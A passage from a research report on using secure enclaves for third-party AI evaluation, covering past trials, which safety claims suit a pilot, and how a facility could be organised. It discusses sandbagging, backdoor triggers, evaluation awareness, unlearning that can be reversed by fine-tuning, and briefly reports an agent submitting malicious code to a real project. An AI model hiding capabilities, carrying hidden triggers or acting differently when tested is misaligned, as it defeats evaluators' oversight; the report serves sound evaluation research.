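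Verma and Drean generally ran each configuration once, so small differences between their figures may be noise. They also sell enclaves, but they published results that make their own product look slow, which is some reason to trust them.

They also describe a gap in the protection of large models. A model too large for one GPU has to pass partial results between several. Hopper machines leave this traffic unencrypted even in confidential mode, while Blackwell machines encrypt it. Pour Demain's eight H200s were Hopper chips, so someone with physical access might in principle have tapped the links and read activations. The exposure did no harm because the model was open, but a developer of a large proprietary model has good reason to insist on newer hardware.

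### Questions sent to private data

In some trials between organisations, the owner of the private material ran the outsider's code on its own servers, without an enclave, and sent back the answer.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes a 2023 trial of this kind with Dailymotion, a French video site. Dailymotion loaded data about its recommendations onto a secure server running OpenMined's software and gave outside researchers mock data to use when writing their code. It then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the site's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. They did this without seeing the real data, but Dailymotion could have refused any question it disliked.

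OpenMined later tried the same approach on AI training data with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but AISI had contributed a non-public collection with many references to three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones.

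The evaluator searched for each agent by keyword, using a standard method that ranks documents higher when they often use a word that is rare elsewhere. EleutherAI checked the results and released only a summary.

| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

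OpenMined thinks "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways. It also argues that the search did not need to find every relevant document, since the question was only whether the data contained the agents at all. This is fair if the search finds them. But a developer would more likely claim that hazardous material is absent, and a search that misses 40% of the relevant documents is weak support for that claim. Many of the missed documents described products and reagents, so the search might overlook a whole type of text. OpenMined also notes that large models can learn from a few loosely related documents.

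The evaluator could calculate these percentages only because the researchers already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know this for a real developer's data, so OpenMined advises evaluators to first measure how well a search works on material they already know. A search by meaning might have worked better, but the project did not try one.

The larger weakness was that EleutherAI ran the search itself. The evaluator had no proof that EleutherAI had used the agreed code or searched the promised data, and OpenMined left this problem to future work. A dishonest developer could remove incriminating documents before the search. An enclave could prove which code ran and, if it hashed the data, which files the code read. But someone would still have to show that the developer had trained the model on those files.

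### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI tested an enclave together in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that this was, to their knowledge, the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. The model and test data were both public. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and very small OpenAI model, instead of one of its own, and AISI supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, instead of a secret test.

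Each organisation kept its material on its own servers, and the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the material and submitted it with rules on permitted inputs and outputs. Staff at both organisations reviewed and signed the code before the enclave fetched the real material. The result went only to the researcher who had started the run, and the enclave then shut down. A shared log recorded each step.

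With everyone on the same call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the computation, run it and return the result. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the material, running the model and sending back the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* gives a compatible but much less precise figure of "under two hours" for the run.

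The 2024 account concludes that human coordination takes far more time than computing. This was almost inevitable in a test of five questions on a tiny model, and a large test might run for hours on the GPUs. But the 28 minutes also leave out much of the human work. None of the material was secret, so the reviewers had little to argue about, and the time spent on any legal agreements before the call was not counted. The organisers listed the time each party needed to gather its approvals as one of their measures, but published no figure for it.

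Neither side's code was private, so the evaluator could see the model's full architecture and Anthropic could read the evaluation code, although the design would have hidden the test questions. Participants also found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without making them read the certificates.

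Trask and colleagues also warned in 2024 that larger systems might leak information in new ways. When a model runs on many GPUs, the timing of messages between them could reveal something about its design, even if the messages are encrypted. The reports on the later trials describe no test for this.

### Double-blind tests of Gemini

The first trials in which both sides kept information secret took place in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI first tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with MLCommons' reserved prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

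Trask and colleagues note that MLCommons' MedPerf platform had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in an enclave on Google's cloud. But as far as they know, nobody had used the technology to protect one organisation's "frontier-class" proprietary model and another's closed benchmark at the same time. "Frontier-class" is too strong a term for Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model that Google had released the year before.

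The AVERI test ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave, where Google's server software ran the model and communicated with the other programs through a channel inside the machine. The weights presumably took up less than 80 GB, while GLM-5.1 would need 744 GB at one byte per weight.

MLCommons' prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Outside suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms. AVERI had representatives in the MLCommons working groups that drew up the hazard categories and grading criteria, but MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within those groups.

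AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Google could not read the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined, and neither evaluator could see the weights. This protected the benchmark well but prevented Google from checking the grading. A developer that received a bad score would have to accept it or ask to see at least some of the answers. The published accounts do not say who held the keys or graded the answers in the Singapore test.

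The weaknesses that Trask and colleagues acknowledge all made the evaluators more dependent on Google:

- AVERI accepted some Google code that it could not fully check, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering for a project of this size.
- Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. They cannot reproduce an individual build, however, because the process uses private signing keys.
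- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than the technical report supports. The enclave should prevent accidental exposure, but if Google had tried to read the prompts, the evaluators would have had fewer independent ways to detect it than the design intends.

The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect because Microsoft ran the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA, not Anthropic, verified the attestation. A future test could also put Gemini on another company's cloud, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's staff not to attack the hardware that held its weights. After attacks such as TEE.fail, it might well refuse. A guarded site run by neither party would suit both better.

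The accounts published by Google DeepMind and OpenMined, and their joint technical report, omit the scores, the number of prompts the evaluators used and the length of the runs. A trial of confidentiality can succeed without a published score, and there may be good reasons to withhold one for prompts about weapons. But without scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the model did worse on prompts it could never have seen than on the benchmark's ordinary prompts, a comparison that would have shown whether the secrecy was worth the effort.

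The accounts also do not mention any attempt to extract the prompts or the weights. The evidence for secrecy is therefore the design and the parties' willingness to trust it with real material. That willingness counts as some evidence because Google's security and legal staff took part and the company risked exposing a commercial model. On the evaluators' side, MLCommons risked prompts that it would have had to replace if they leaked.

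Trask and colleagues call legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, but they cite the 2024 trial and give no timings of their own. Lawyers and engineers working with real secrets must have needed far longer than 28 minutes, and knowing how much longer would help anyone planning the next trial.

They also speculate that enclaves could help contain a capable model during a hacking test. If the model tried to alter its weights or its surroundings, they write, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems doubtful, because the enclave computes its hashes at start-up and a later change in memory would not affect them. Detecting such a change would require repeated checks while the software ran.

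### Inside access to a proprietary model

The trials differ most in whose secrets were at stake and in what the evaluator could see.

| Trial | Secret material | What the evaluator received |
|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | None | Scores |
| Pour Demain, GLM-5.1 | None | Activations |
| OpenMined and EleutherAI | Part of a training dataset | A summary of search results |
| OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI | None | The result of a five-row test |
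| AVERI and MLCommons, Gemini | Model weights and prompts | The model's answers |
| Singapore's institute, Gemini | Model weights and prompts | Not described in detail |

The Gemini pilots showed that a developer and an evaluator can agree to test a small proprietary model while each keeps its main secret, provided the evaluator is willing to rely on the developer to some extent. Pour Demain showed that interpretability tools can run in an enclave on a model of several hundred billion parameters at a tolerable speed. No published trial has given an outside evaluator protected access to the internals of a leading proprietary model.

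Computing power is probably not the obstacle. The slowdowns are moderate, and Blackwell machines close an earlier security gap by encrypting data that passes between GPUs. The next milestone for Trask and colleagues is to use clusters of many machines, which would make it possible to evaluate much larger models.

Getting a developer to agree looks harder. Google did not remove all its private code from the software for one small model that returned only text, and a leading model spread over many GPUs would probably depend on more such code. The evaluator would also ask for activations, which reveal more about a model's design than its answers do. Pour Demain could choose its own limits on what left the enclave because GLM-5.1 was already public. A developer with a secret architecture would want to negotiate each limit, and no trial has yet shown how long that would take or whether the data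 the developer still allowed out would be enough for a useful test.

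## Which claims suit early testing

A first pilot has time to test only a few claims. If the parties pick one that nobody yet knows how to test, they may learn that the enclave works but will learn little about the model. Six conditions for choosing a claim seem reasonable, though they are inferred from the trials and experiments so far and are not an established standard.

1. Some possible result would refute the claim.
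2. Researchers can build models that are known to violate it.
3. Researchers have tried the test method on open models and published how well it worked.
4. The test runs automatically on one fixed version of the model.
5. The result fits in a few numbers.
6. Secure access lets the evaluator do something that an ordinary interface does not.

### Reasons for the six conditions

A test can look strict and still be unable to refute the claim it checks. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made small models forget invented facts, then compared how well each model predicted the forgotten facts and similar facts it had never seen. With four facts of each kind, there are only 70 ways to order the two groups, so even the order that most strongly suggests a model remembers has a 1/70 (0.014) probability of arising by chance. Yang and Yeung were testing up to 20 models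 at a time and needed a probability below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to fail one. The test therefore passed all 820 models, and would have done so however much they remembered. With 16 never-seen facts, there are 4,845 possible orders, and the test failed 498 of the same models.

Planted-flaw models can be used to check the facility as well as to score the method. If a method catches a planted flaw on an ordinary server but misses it in the enclave, the evaluator can find out that something is wrong with the enclave's software before the developer's model arrives.

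One reason to test methods in the open is that bugs in the evaluation program are easier to notice. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) describes an error in how an evaluation program padded prompts to equal length. A model that could recall all of a set of facts appeared to recall only 38% of them, and the program gave no warning. Someone who can read individual answers has a fair chance of noticing such a fault, and a much better chance than an evaluator who receives only a final score from an enclave.

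Automatic tests suit a pilot because each new experiment may need another code review, which Trask and colleagues already consider a bottleneck. Short numerical results make it easier to agree on what may leave the enclave. A researcher's written account of a suspicious activation pattern might be more informative, but the developer would want to check it for trade secrets first.

An enclave is worth using only if it hides prompts that the developer would otherwise see, or allows something that the developer would otherwise refuse, such as fine-tuning on secret examples. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their automated investigator did best with tools that only send text to the model and read its replies, so protected access to a model's internals may help a search for hidden objectives less than one might expect.

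*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* also recommends a limited pilot. It names three properties that black-box testing cannot reliably detect: suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and inadequately removed hazardous knowledge. Claims about all three meet the condition that secure access adds something, but they do less well on the other five conditions. Claims about removed knowledge meet most of these, claims about suppressed capabilities meet some, and there is still no method with a good record for testing claims about covert mechanisms. Two claims not on the paper's list also do well against the six conditions: that the tested model is the released one, and that the model rarely gives prohibited answers to secret prompts.

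### Six claims compared

In the table, a positive result means that the test found a flaw. AL3 is the deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose.

| Claim | Access needed | Positive result | Negative result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | A hash of the weights from the test and from the public service | The weights differ, perhaps for a harmless reason such as compression | The weights match, which is no evidence that they are safe | Now for the test, later for the public service |
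| The violation rate on secret prompts is below a threshold | Encrypted prompts and answers | The claim is false for these prompts | The rate is low on these prompts and others like them | Now |
| The model no longer has certain hazardous knowledge | Fine-tuning and token probabilities | The knowledge is easier to recover than in a model that never had it | The agreed attacks did not recover it | Now on small models, later on leading ones |
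| The model is not suppressing a capability | Fine-tuning on worked examples | The model can do better, perhaps because the training taught it to | Training of this kind does not help | Later |
| The model has no hidden trigger or objective | Activations and weights (AL3), ideally with training data | A trigger that works on demand is proof; a suspicious feature is only a lead | The method found nothing, which means little unless its miss rate is known | Not yet |
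| The model's behaviour does not depend on recognising a test | Activations and the ability to alter them (AL3) | Behaviour changes with the signal, or from side effects of altering it | The model does not react to tests, or the method missed the signal | Not yet |

**The released model.** An evaluator can check this test by loading a slightly altered copy of the weights, which should produce a different hash. Linking the tested weights to what customers use is harder. *Attestable Audits* proposes that the public service also run in an enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash does not match the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model and its audit result. A developer is unlikely to move its whole service into enclaves for a pilot, but it can agree to record the tested hash now and check some of its public servers later. The hash does not cover the standing instructions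 and classifiers around the model, which can change its behaviour a good deal.

The Gemini trials showed that the parties can test a model's violation rate, but no rate was published. A pilot could set a threshold in advance and publish whether the model met it. To check the scoring, the developer could also supply a helpful-only version of the model, which should fail.

**Suppressed capability.** *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this claim from the one about removed knowledge. A model is concealing an ability if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights. If none can, the paper counts the ability as erased, even though light fine-tuning may restore some of it.

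Methods for detecting concealment are still unreliable, and Taylor and colleagues' game was too small to estimate the methods' error rates. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. A developer could more easily defend an upper limit on a score, such as "after training on 16 worked examples, the model scores below 60%".

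**Hidden triggers and objectives.** Progress is quickest on simple triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from case to case. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that triggers remain hard to detect if they change or depend on a feature of the text instead of a set phrase. A claim limited to fixed-output backdoors might be ready for testing fairly soon, but claims about hidden objectives are further off.

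Researchers now have a model they can use to score methods for detecting unspoken awareness of being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker more often when told in its instructions that it is being evaluated, and almost never when told that it is not. Changing the model's activations shifted this behaviour less effectively than changing its instructions. This is discouraging for evaluators who hope to switch off test awareness by changing activations, though the result comes from a single planted behaviour.

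### What a clean result can show

A test can prove that a model has a flaw, but it can only reduce the chance that an undiscovered flaw remains. If an evaluator finds a phrase that makes a model sabotage code, anyone with access to the model can type the phrase and see the result. But an evaluator that finds no such phrase may not have tried the right one, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Che and colleagues point out that this is far more than the number of particles in the known universe.

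The value of a clean result depends on how often the method catches planted flaws. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a fixed-output backdoor. The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 planted backdoors, or about 12%. If it never raises false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance to (0.1 × 0.12) / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9), or about 1.3%. But if real backdoors are harder to find than planted ones and the scanner misses half of them, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 5%. Nobody knows which estimate is closer for a leading model.

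Some positive results are also weaker than proof. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes testing a method on a model whose backdoor had a trigger based on the word "deployment". The method ranked deployment-like phrases as the most suspicious prompts, but none of them set off the backdoor. An evaluator would have had a good lead but no demonstration of the backdoor. The claim about matching weights is unusual in that a negative result is nearly conclusive, because it is practically impossible to find different weights with the same hash.

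### A worked claim about removed knowledge

"Removed" can mean several things. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes a model that no longer gives the answers, a model that holds the knowledge more weakly inside, and a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the material. The last meaning is the strictest, and it gives the evaluator something definite to compare against. A developer might word the claim like this, with invented numbers:

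> The model with this hash scores at most four percentage points higher on the evaluator's hidden virology questions than a comparison model that never trained on the material. This holds before any attack and after each of three agreed fine-tuning runs, which are the same for both models.

The comparison model is the expensive part. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text and others on a version with documents related to hazardous biology filtered out. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power, so most of the expense of a comparison model comes from training it.

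Training a comparison model is affordable for a small model but not for a leading one, because the comparison model has to match the tested model in size and training. A larger model might learn more from the same attack. A pilot could therefore use a small commercial model. The developer could also apply the removal method from its leading model to a pair of small models, but this would test the method and not the leading model itself.

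The evaluator also needs a model that hides the knowledge. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of fictional people, then trained copies to stop giving some of the birthplaces while their lower layers stayed frozen, which preserved the knowledge in those layers. The copies were almost indistinguishable by their answers alone from models that had never learned the facts, but probes could tell them apart, and so could the speed at which the models relearned. Before testing the developer's model, the evaluator should check that its own test can also distinguish hidden knowledge from knowledge that was never learned.

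**The attack budget.** Each of the three fine-tuning runs would answer a different question:

- A run on ordinary encyclopaedia text shows whether the knowledge is still present, because such text teaches the model almost nothing about virology. O'Brien and colleagues found that this kind of training quickly undid circuit breaking, the method listed earlier as representation rerouting, but did not affect the filtered models.
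- A run of 16 steps on up to 128 biology passages, the limit that Che and colleagues used, shows what someone who had stolen the weights could recover cheaply.
- A run of 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers shows what a determined thief could recover. It took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. With the slowdowns that Verma and Drean measured for fine-tuning in enclaves, it would take roughly 21 to 25 hours.

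A single run would provide less evidence. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses one fixed budget of 50 documents and at most 500 steps, and notes that testing at a single budget can rank removal methods but cannot show how robust any of them is in absolute terms.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", meaning how much new information the attack itself may supply. The comparison model also helps here, because information from the biology papers should raise both models' scores, so the claim depends on the difference between them.

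Skipping the fine-tuning would save time but make the test easy to cheat. In 12 of 45 cases, Yang and Yeung passed all their tests that did not retrain the model by lowering the logits of the answers it was supposed to have forgotten by a fixed amount.

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing well, without knowing the subject. On the public WMDP-Bio test, O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They made a stricter version by dropping questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, the model rated each possible answer separately without seeing the alternatives. The evaluator should write secret questions in both formats, since Feng and colleagues found that the format can change the verdict.

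The claim also needs a condition that the model retains its knowledge of harmless biology. Otherwise, a developer could pass by ruining the model's knowledge of biology altogether. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the usual check, a broad general-knowledge test, has few related questions and can miss serious damage to neighbouring subjects.

A pass threshold set in advance as a round number may be impossible to meet. Yang and Yeung set fixed limits for judging whether a model had forgotten certain facts, then applied them to models that had never seen those facts. Those models passed every limit in only 1 of 45 cases. One reason is that training twice on the same data does not produce identical models. The developer should therefore train the comparison model more than once, and the parties should base the margin on how much the copies differ. A margin of four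 points would be too strict if two copies differed by six. The parties should agree on the formula before anyone sees the tested model's score.

If the tested model exceeds the margin, the claim is false, whether the model remembered the virology or relearned it. If it stays within the margin, the evaluator can say only that these attacks and questions did not show that the model retains the knowledge. The model may still retain it. Among the models that passed Yang and Yeung's screening test, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

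Yang and Yeung also allow a verdict of "uncertified", which would apply here if the comparison models varied too much or the test failed to detect the model that hides its knowledge. If evaluators had to choose between pass and fail, those faults would lead to false assurance.

Extra measurements may disagree with the fine-tuning results. Kaleem found that probes detected no more knowledge in some models trained to forget facts than in models never taught them, yet the models trained to forget relearned the facts much faster. Under this wording, fast relearning would refute the claim whatever the probes found. Token probabilities provide another inexpensive check. Every model that Kaleem had trained to forget gave the correct answer a far lower probability than a never-taught model did. This suggests that training had suppressed the answer without removing the knowledge, but it does not show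 that an attacker could recover it.

A model that clearly passed could still be useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. Older removal methods did poorly, but a newer one might pass. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a technique that left less knowledge to recover at the same starting accuracy.

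### Claims to leave out of a first pilot

The claim "This model poses no risk of loss of control" is too broad to test. Its truth depends on what the model can do, what it would try to do, how people deploy it and who monitors it. No single result would refute it, and researchers cannot build a model with a known amount of this risk. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims in this area. Evaluators sometimes cannot answer even a narrower question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

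Long agent tasks on the open internet conflict with the enclave's limits on outgoing traffic. A search query could reveal part of a secret prompt to whoever runs the site. Websites also change, so a second run would not be the same test. Agents could also harm outsiders, as AISI discovered when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project. An evaluator could copy some websites into the enclave, but the claim would then cover only behaviour on those copies.

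Checking claims about a company's internal conduct requires evidence that even the full model weights do not contain, such as source code and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues class access to such material as "outside-the-box" access. An enclave could process confidential company records, but attestation cannot show that the company supplied all of them. Auditors would need interviews, site visits and some power to ask for missing documents.

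### Whether easy claims matter enough

Choosing claims this way favours those that are easy to test, which may be the least important. Few people who worry about advanced AI are mainly concerned with whether a model answers nine prohibited questions or 11. A successful pilot could do harm if the developer advertised its model as "securely audited" and customers assumed the audit had checked for hidden objectives.

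Modest claims can still be useful. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, which includes violation rates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists support for procurement decisions among the benefits of third-party evaluation, and a hospital or bank choosing a model may care a great deal about how often it breaks its rules.

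A stronger reply is that harder tests will need many of the same procedures. Apollo Research expects the most dangerous systems to require white-box tests, and concludes that developers and evaluators should build and refine the procedures for such tests early. An evaluator looking for a hidden objective will still need to know which model weights it has, get its code approved and agree on what may leave the facility. If the parties first try these steps on a claim that nobody knows how to test, they will not be able to tell whether a poor result came from the facility or the method.

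This reply works only if the pilot includes a harder test than sending prompts and scoring answers. Another violation-rate test on a small model would mostly repeat the Gemini trials. The claim about removed knowledge is a better choice for the main test because testing it requires fine-tuning a proprietary model, which no published trial has done in an enclave. Checking the violation rate and the matching hash as well would add little work, since the model would already be loaded in the enclave.

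## How a limited pilot facility can be organised

No one has yet run a standing facility for secure evaluation, so a plan for one has to draw on related experience. The strongest evidence comes from institutes' published accounts of their own tests, including one that went badly wrong. These accounts are first-hand but cover few events. Expert workshops have produced lists of risks and safeguards, based on informed judgement and very little measurement. Proposals are weaker evidence still, such as the deployment arrangements in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which nobody has yet tried.

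### Where the machine stands

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to run a secret test on someone else's model. The test can run on the model owner's servers, on the test owner's, on those of a third party that both trust, in an enclave, or through a cryptographic protocol in which neither side hands over anything readable. The Microsoft researchers timed the last three on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Each question took 0.0530 seconds with the trusted third party, 0.0535 in the enclave and 12.3 with the protocol. The protocol also sent about 199 terabytes between the two sides for a test of 5,153 questions, and it assumes that both know the model's architecture. In this setting, an enclave therefore adds almost no time, while the protocol is impractical for a pilot on a large model.

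Rajore and colleagues describe an enclave as closed to everyone, "including the service hosting it", but they wrote that before TEE.fail and similar physical attacks. Whoever hosts the enclave is therefore still partly a trusted third party, and the parties should choose the host with the least use for what it could steal.

| | Developer hosts | Neutral operator hosts | Evaluator or government hosts |
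|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware | The developer or its cloud business | A cloud company or specialist firm | The evaluator or a state body |
| Who can switch it off | The developer | The operator, and whoever rents the machine | The evaluator or state body |
| What the host could steal | The test questions | Both sides' secrets | The weights |
| How anyone might notice | Marked questions turn up in a later model | Broken seals, gaps in the site's records, or either of the other signs | The weights appear in public |
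| Published example | The Gemini trials | The 2024 rehearsal; Pour Demain's test | None with an enclave |

Whoever hosts the facility, the developer could supply the wrong model and the evaluator could hide secrets in its results. Hashes address the first problem and checks on the output address the second, so the choice of host mainly affects the risks of theft and interruption.

Hosting the pilot at the developer is the quickest option because the weights never leave the company. The evaluator carries most of the risk, and theft of its questions would be hard to detect. The evaluator could plant a few questions about invented people and later ask new models about them. A model that knew the invented details would almost certainly have trained on the questions. But this method would not detect an employee who merely read the questions and built a filter for similar ones.

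**Neutral operator.** An auditor and a lab both have to trust whoever guards the building. Tinfoil (2026), which supplied the enclaves for Pour Demain's test, argues that attestation lets them agree on a computation without trusting each other, which is fair for the software but doesn't cover physical access. A neutral operator has less reason to read their material than they have to read each other's. However, holding both sets of secrets in one place makes it a target for thieves, and it may want repeat business from developers. The largest cloud companies also build AI models, so a developer may not regard them as neutral.

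The operator can store the weights only in encrypted form. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes such a setup, in which a "key broker" releases the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation. If the developer runs the broker, it keeps control of the model until the test starts. It can also withhold the key, which gives it a second way to prevent an unwelcome run.

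If the evaluator or a government hosts the facility, the developer carries most of the risk. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and somebody posted the full weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta could see that leak, but a spy or rival who copied weights from an evaluator's machine would keep quiet about it. A state body can offer guarded buildings and vetted staff, which a small evaluator cannot, but an American developer might refuse to place its weights in a foreign government's building.

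A neutral operator with a guarded site looks best for a first pilot, provided the developer controls the key. If the parties can't agree on an operator, the developer's own cloud would be an acceptable fallback for questions that are secret but not hazardous. Questions about weapons might justify a government site, because a leak could harm people outside the agreement.

### RUSI's map of risks and controls

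For a developer's security staff, "outside access" can mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the weights. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to break this access into parts. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere, both individually and in three online workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project, though RUSI says the views are not necessarily Google's.

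They sort the risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak:** someone gets round the model's safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone leaks sensitive information by mistake.
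- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access outlasts the agreement, and an attacker uses it.

Weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, is a possible outcome of the others.

Hurel and colleagues then use a matrix to rate each risk for each type of access. They list six types in their summary and seven in the text. The matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Sending prompts and reading answers is rated high for jailbreaks but low for capability reconstruction. Permission to read the model's internals is rated high for both theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change them, which includes fine-tuning,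 is rated high for manipulation, and they consider it the riskiest type overall.

That last rating matters because testing the best claim for a pilot, that hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model, requires fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues explain that manipulation is dangerous because the change persists and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. But an evaluator who fine-tunes a copy inside an enclave does not change the model that customers use. The remaining danger is that the altered copy will answer questions the original would refuse, so the parties have to control its answers.

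The table shows some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves; systems that allow no export | Session logs; staff screening | Duty to destroy data |
| Accidental exposure | Enclaves; secure handling | Training; a plan for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Several login checks; hardware keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access |
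| Lingering access | Logins that expire automatically | Checklist for ending access | Fixed end date |
| Weaponisation | Access that depends on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting of evaluators | Duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours; legal protection for good-faith research |

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for every contractual one. The two parties also share the procedural controls, except that the developer alone approves access and reviews queries to prevent capability reconstruction. This division suits tests on the developer's own servers. In a neutral facility, many of the technical duties would pass to an operator, a role the scheme does not include.

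The scheme has two larger gaps. The list of controls has no row for model manipulation, though it includes "sandboxed fine-tuning" under jailbreaks. None of the seven categories covers a developer that reads an evaluator's secret questions or trains on them, so the scheme addresses only half of the mutual privacy problem.

The ratings are expert opinion. Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative rather than conclusive" and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Nobody has counted how often evaluators leak anything. The ratings are also not fully independent of the Gemini trials, since George Balston of AVERI and Pegah Maham of Google contributed to both. The matrix works well as a checklist for a first meeting between the developer's and evaluator's security staff, but a developer shouldn't cite a "high" rating as proof that it must refuse a request.

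### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the parties are testing the example claim about removed virology on a small commercial model with about seven billion weights, using three comparison models. The procedure below combines Trask and colleagues' software steps with RUSI's controls and some additions, a combination nobody has yet tried.

| Role | Works for | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Model custodian | Developer | Delivers the weights and releases the key |
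| Test lead | Evaluator | Writes the questions and the scoring code |
| Operator | Host | Runs the machine, guards the site and keeps the log |
| Output reviewer | Neither party | Approves what leaves |
| Referee | Neither party | Settles disputes |

The pilot's contract specifies the model version, the kinds of access, the machine hours, the end date and who pays for what. It also covers matters that will be harder to settle after a bad score, such as who may publish and what happens if someone stops a run.

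**Claim and test plan.** The parties agree in advance on the wording of the claim, the formula for the pass mark, the fine-tuning runs and the conditions for calling the result inconclusive. The developer then gives the referee a hash of the weights, and the evaluator a hash of its questions and scoring code. The hashes reveal practically nothing about the files, but they would show if the evaluator added harder questions after seeing the first scores or the developer substituted a safer model.

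During code review, an engineer on each side reads the other side's code, and an automatic check covers the parts that either side has hidden. This step is the most likely to overrun, so it needs a deadline. If the parties miss it, they should drop the disputed function from the test or end the pilot. An evaluator who accepts unreadable code to save time, as AVERI did with some of Google's code, should say so in the published result.

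The pilot starts with a dry run of the whole procedure, using a nonsense model and a few harmless questions. The parties then test two other models, one known to hide the knowledge being tested for and one that never had it. If the test cannot tell these two apart, the pilot stops before anyone has handed over secrets.

In the attested run, each side checks the enclave's attestation report for itself. The custodian then releases the key, the test lead sends the questions, and the remaining steps run automatically. The published result includes the operator's log of every start and stop, so a developer who halts a run after early signs of poor performance will have to explain publicly why it stopped.

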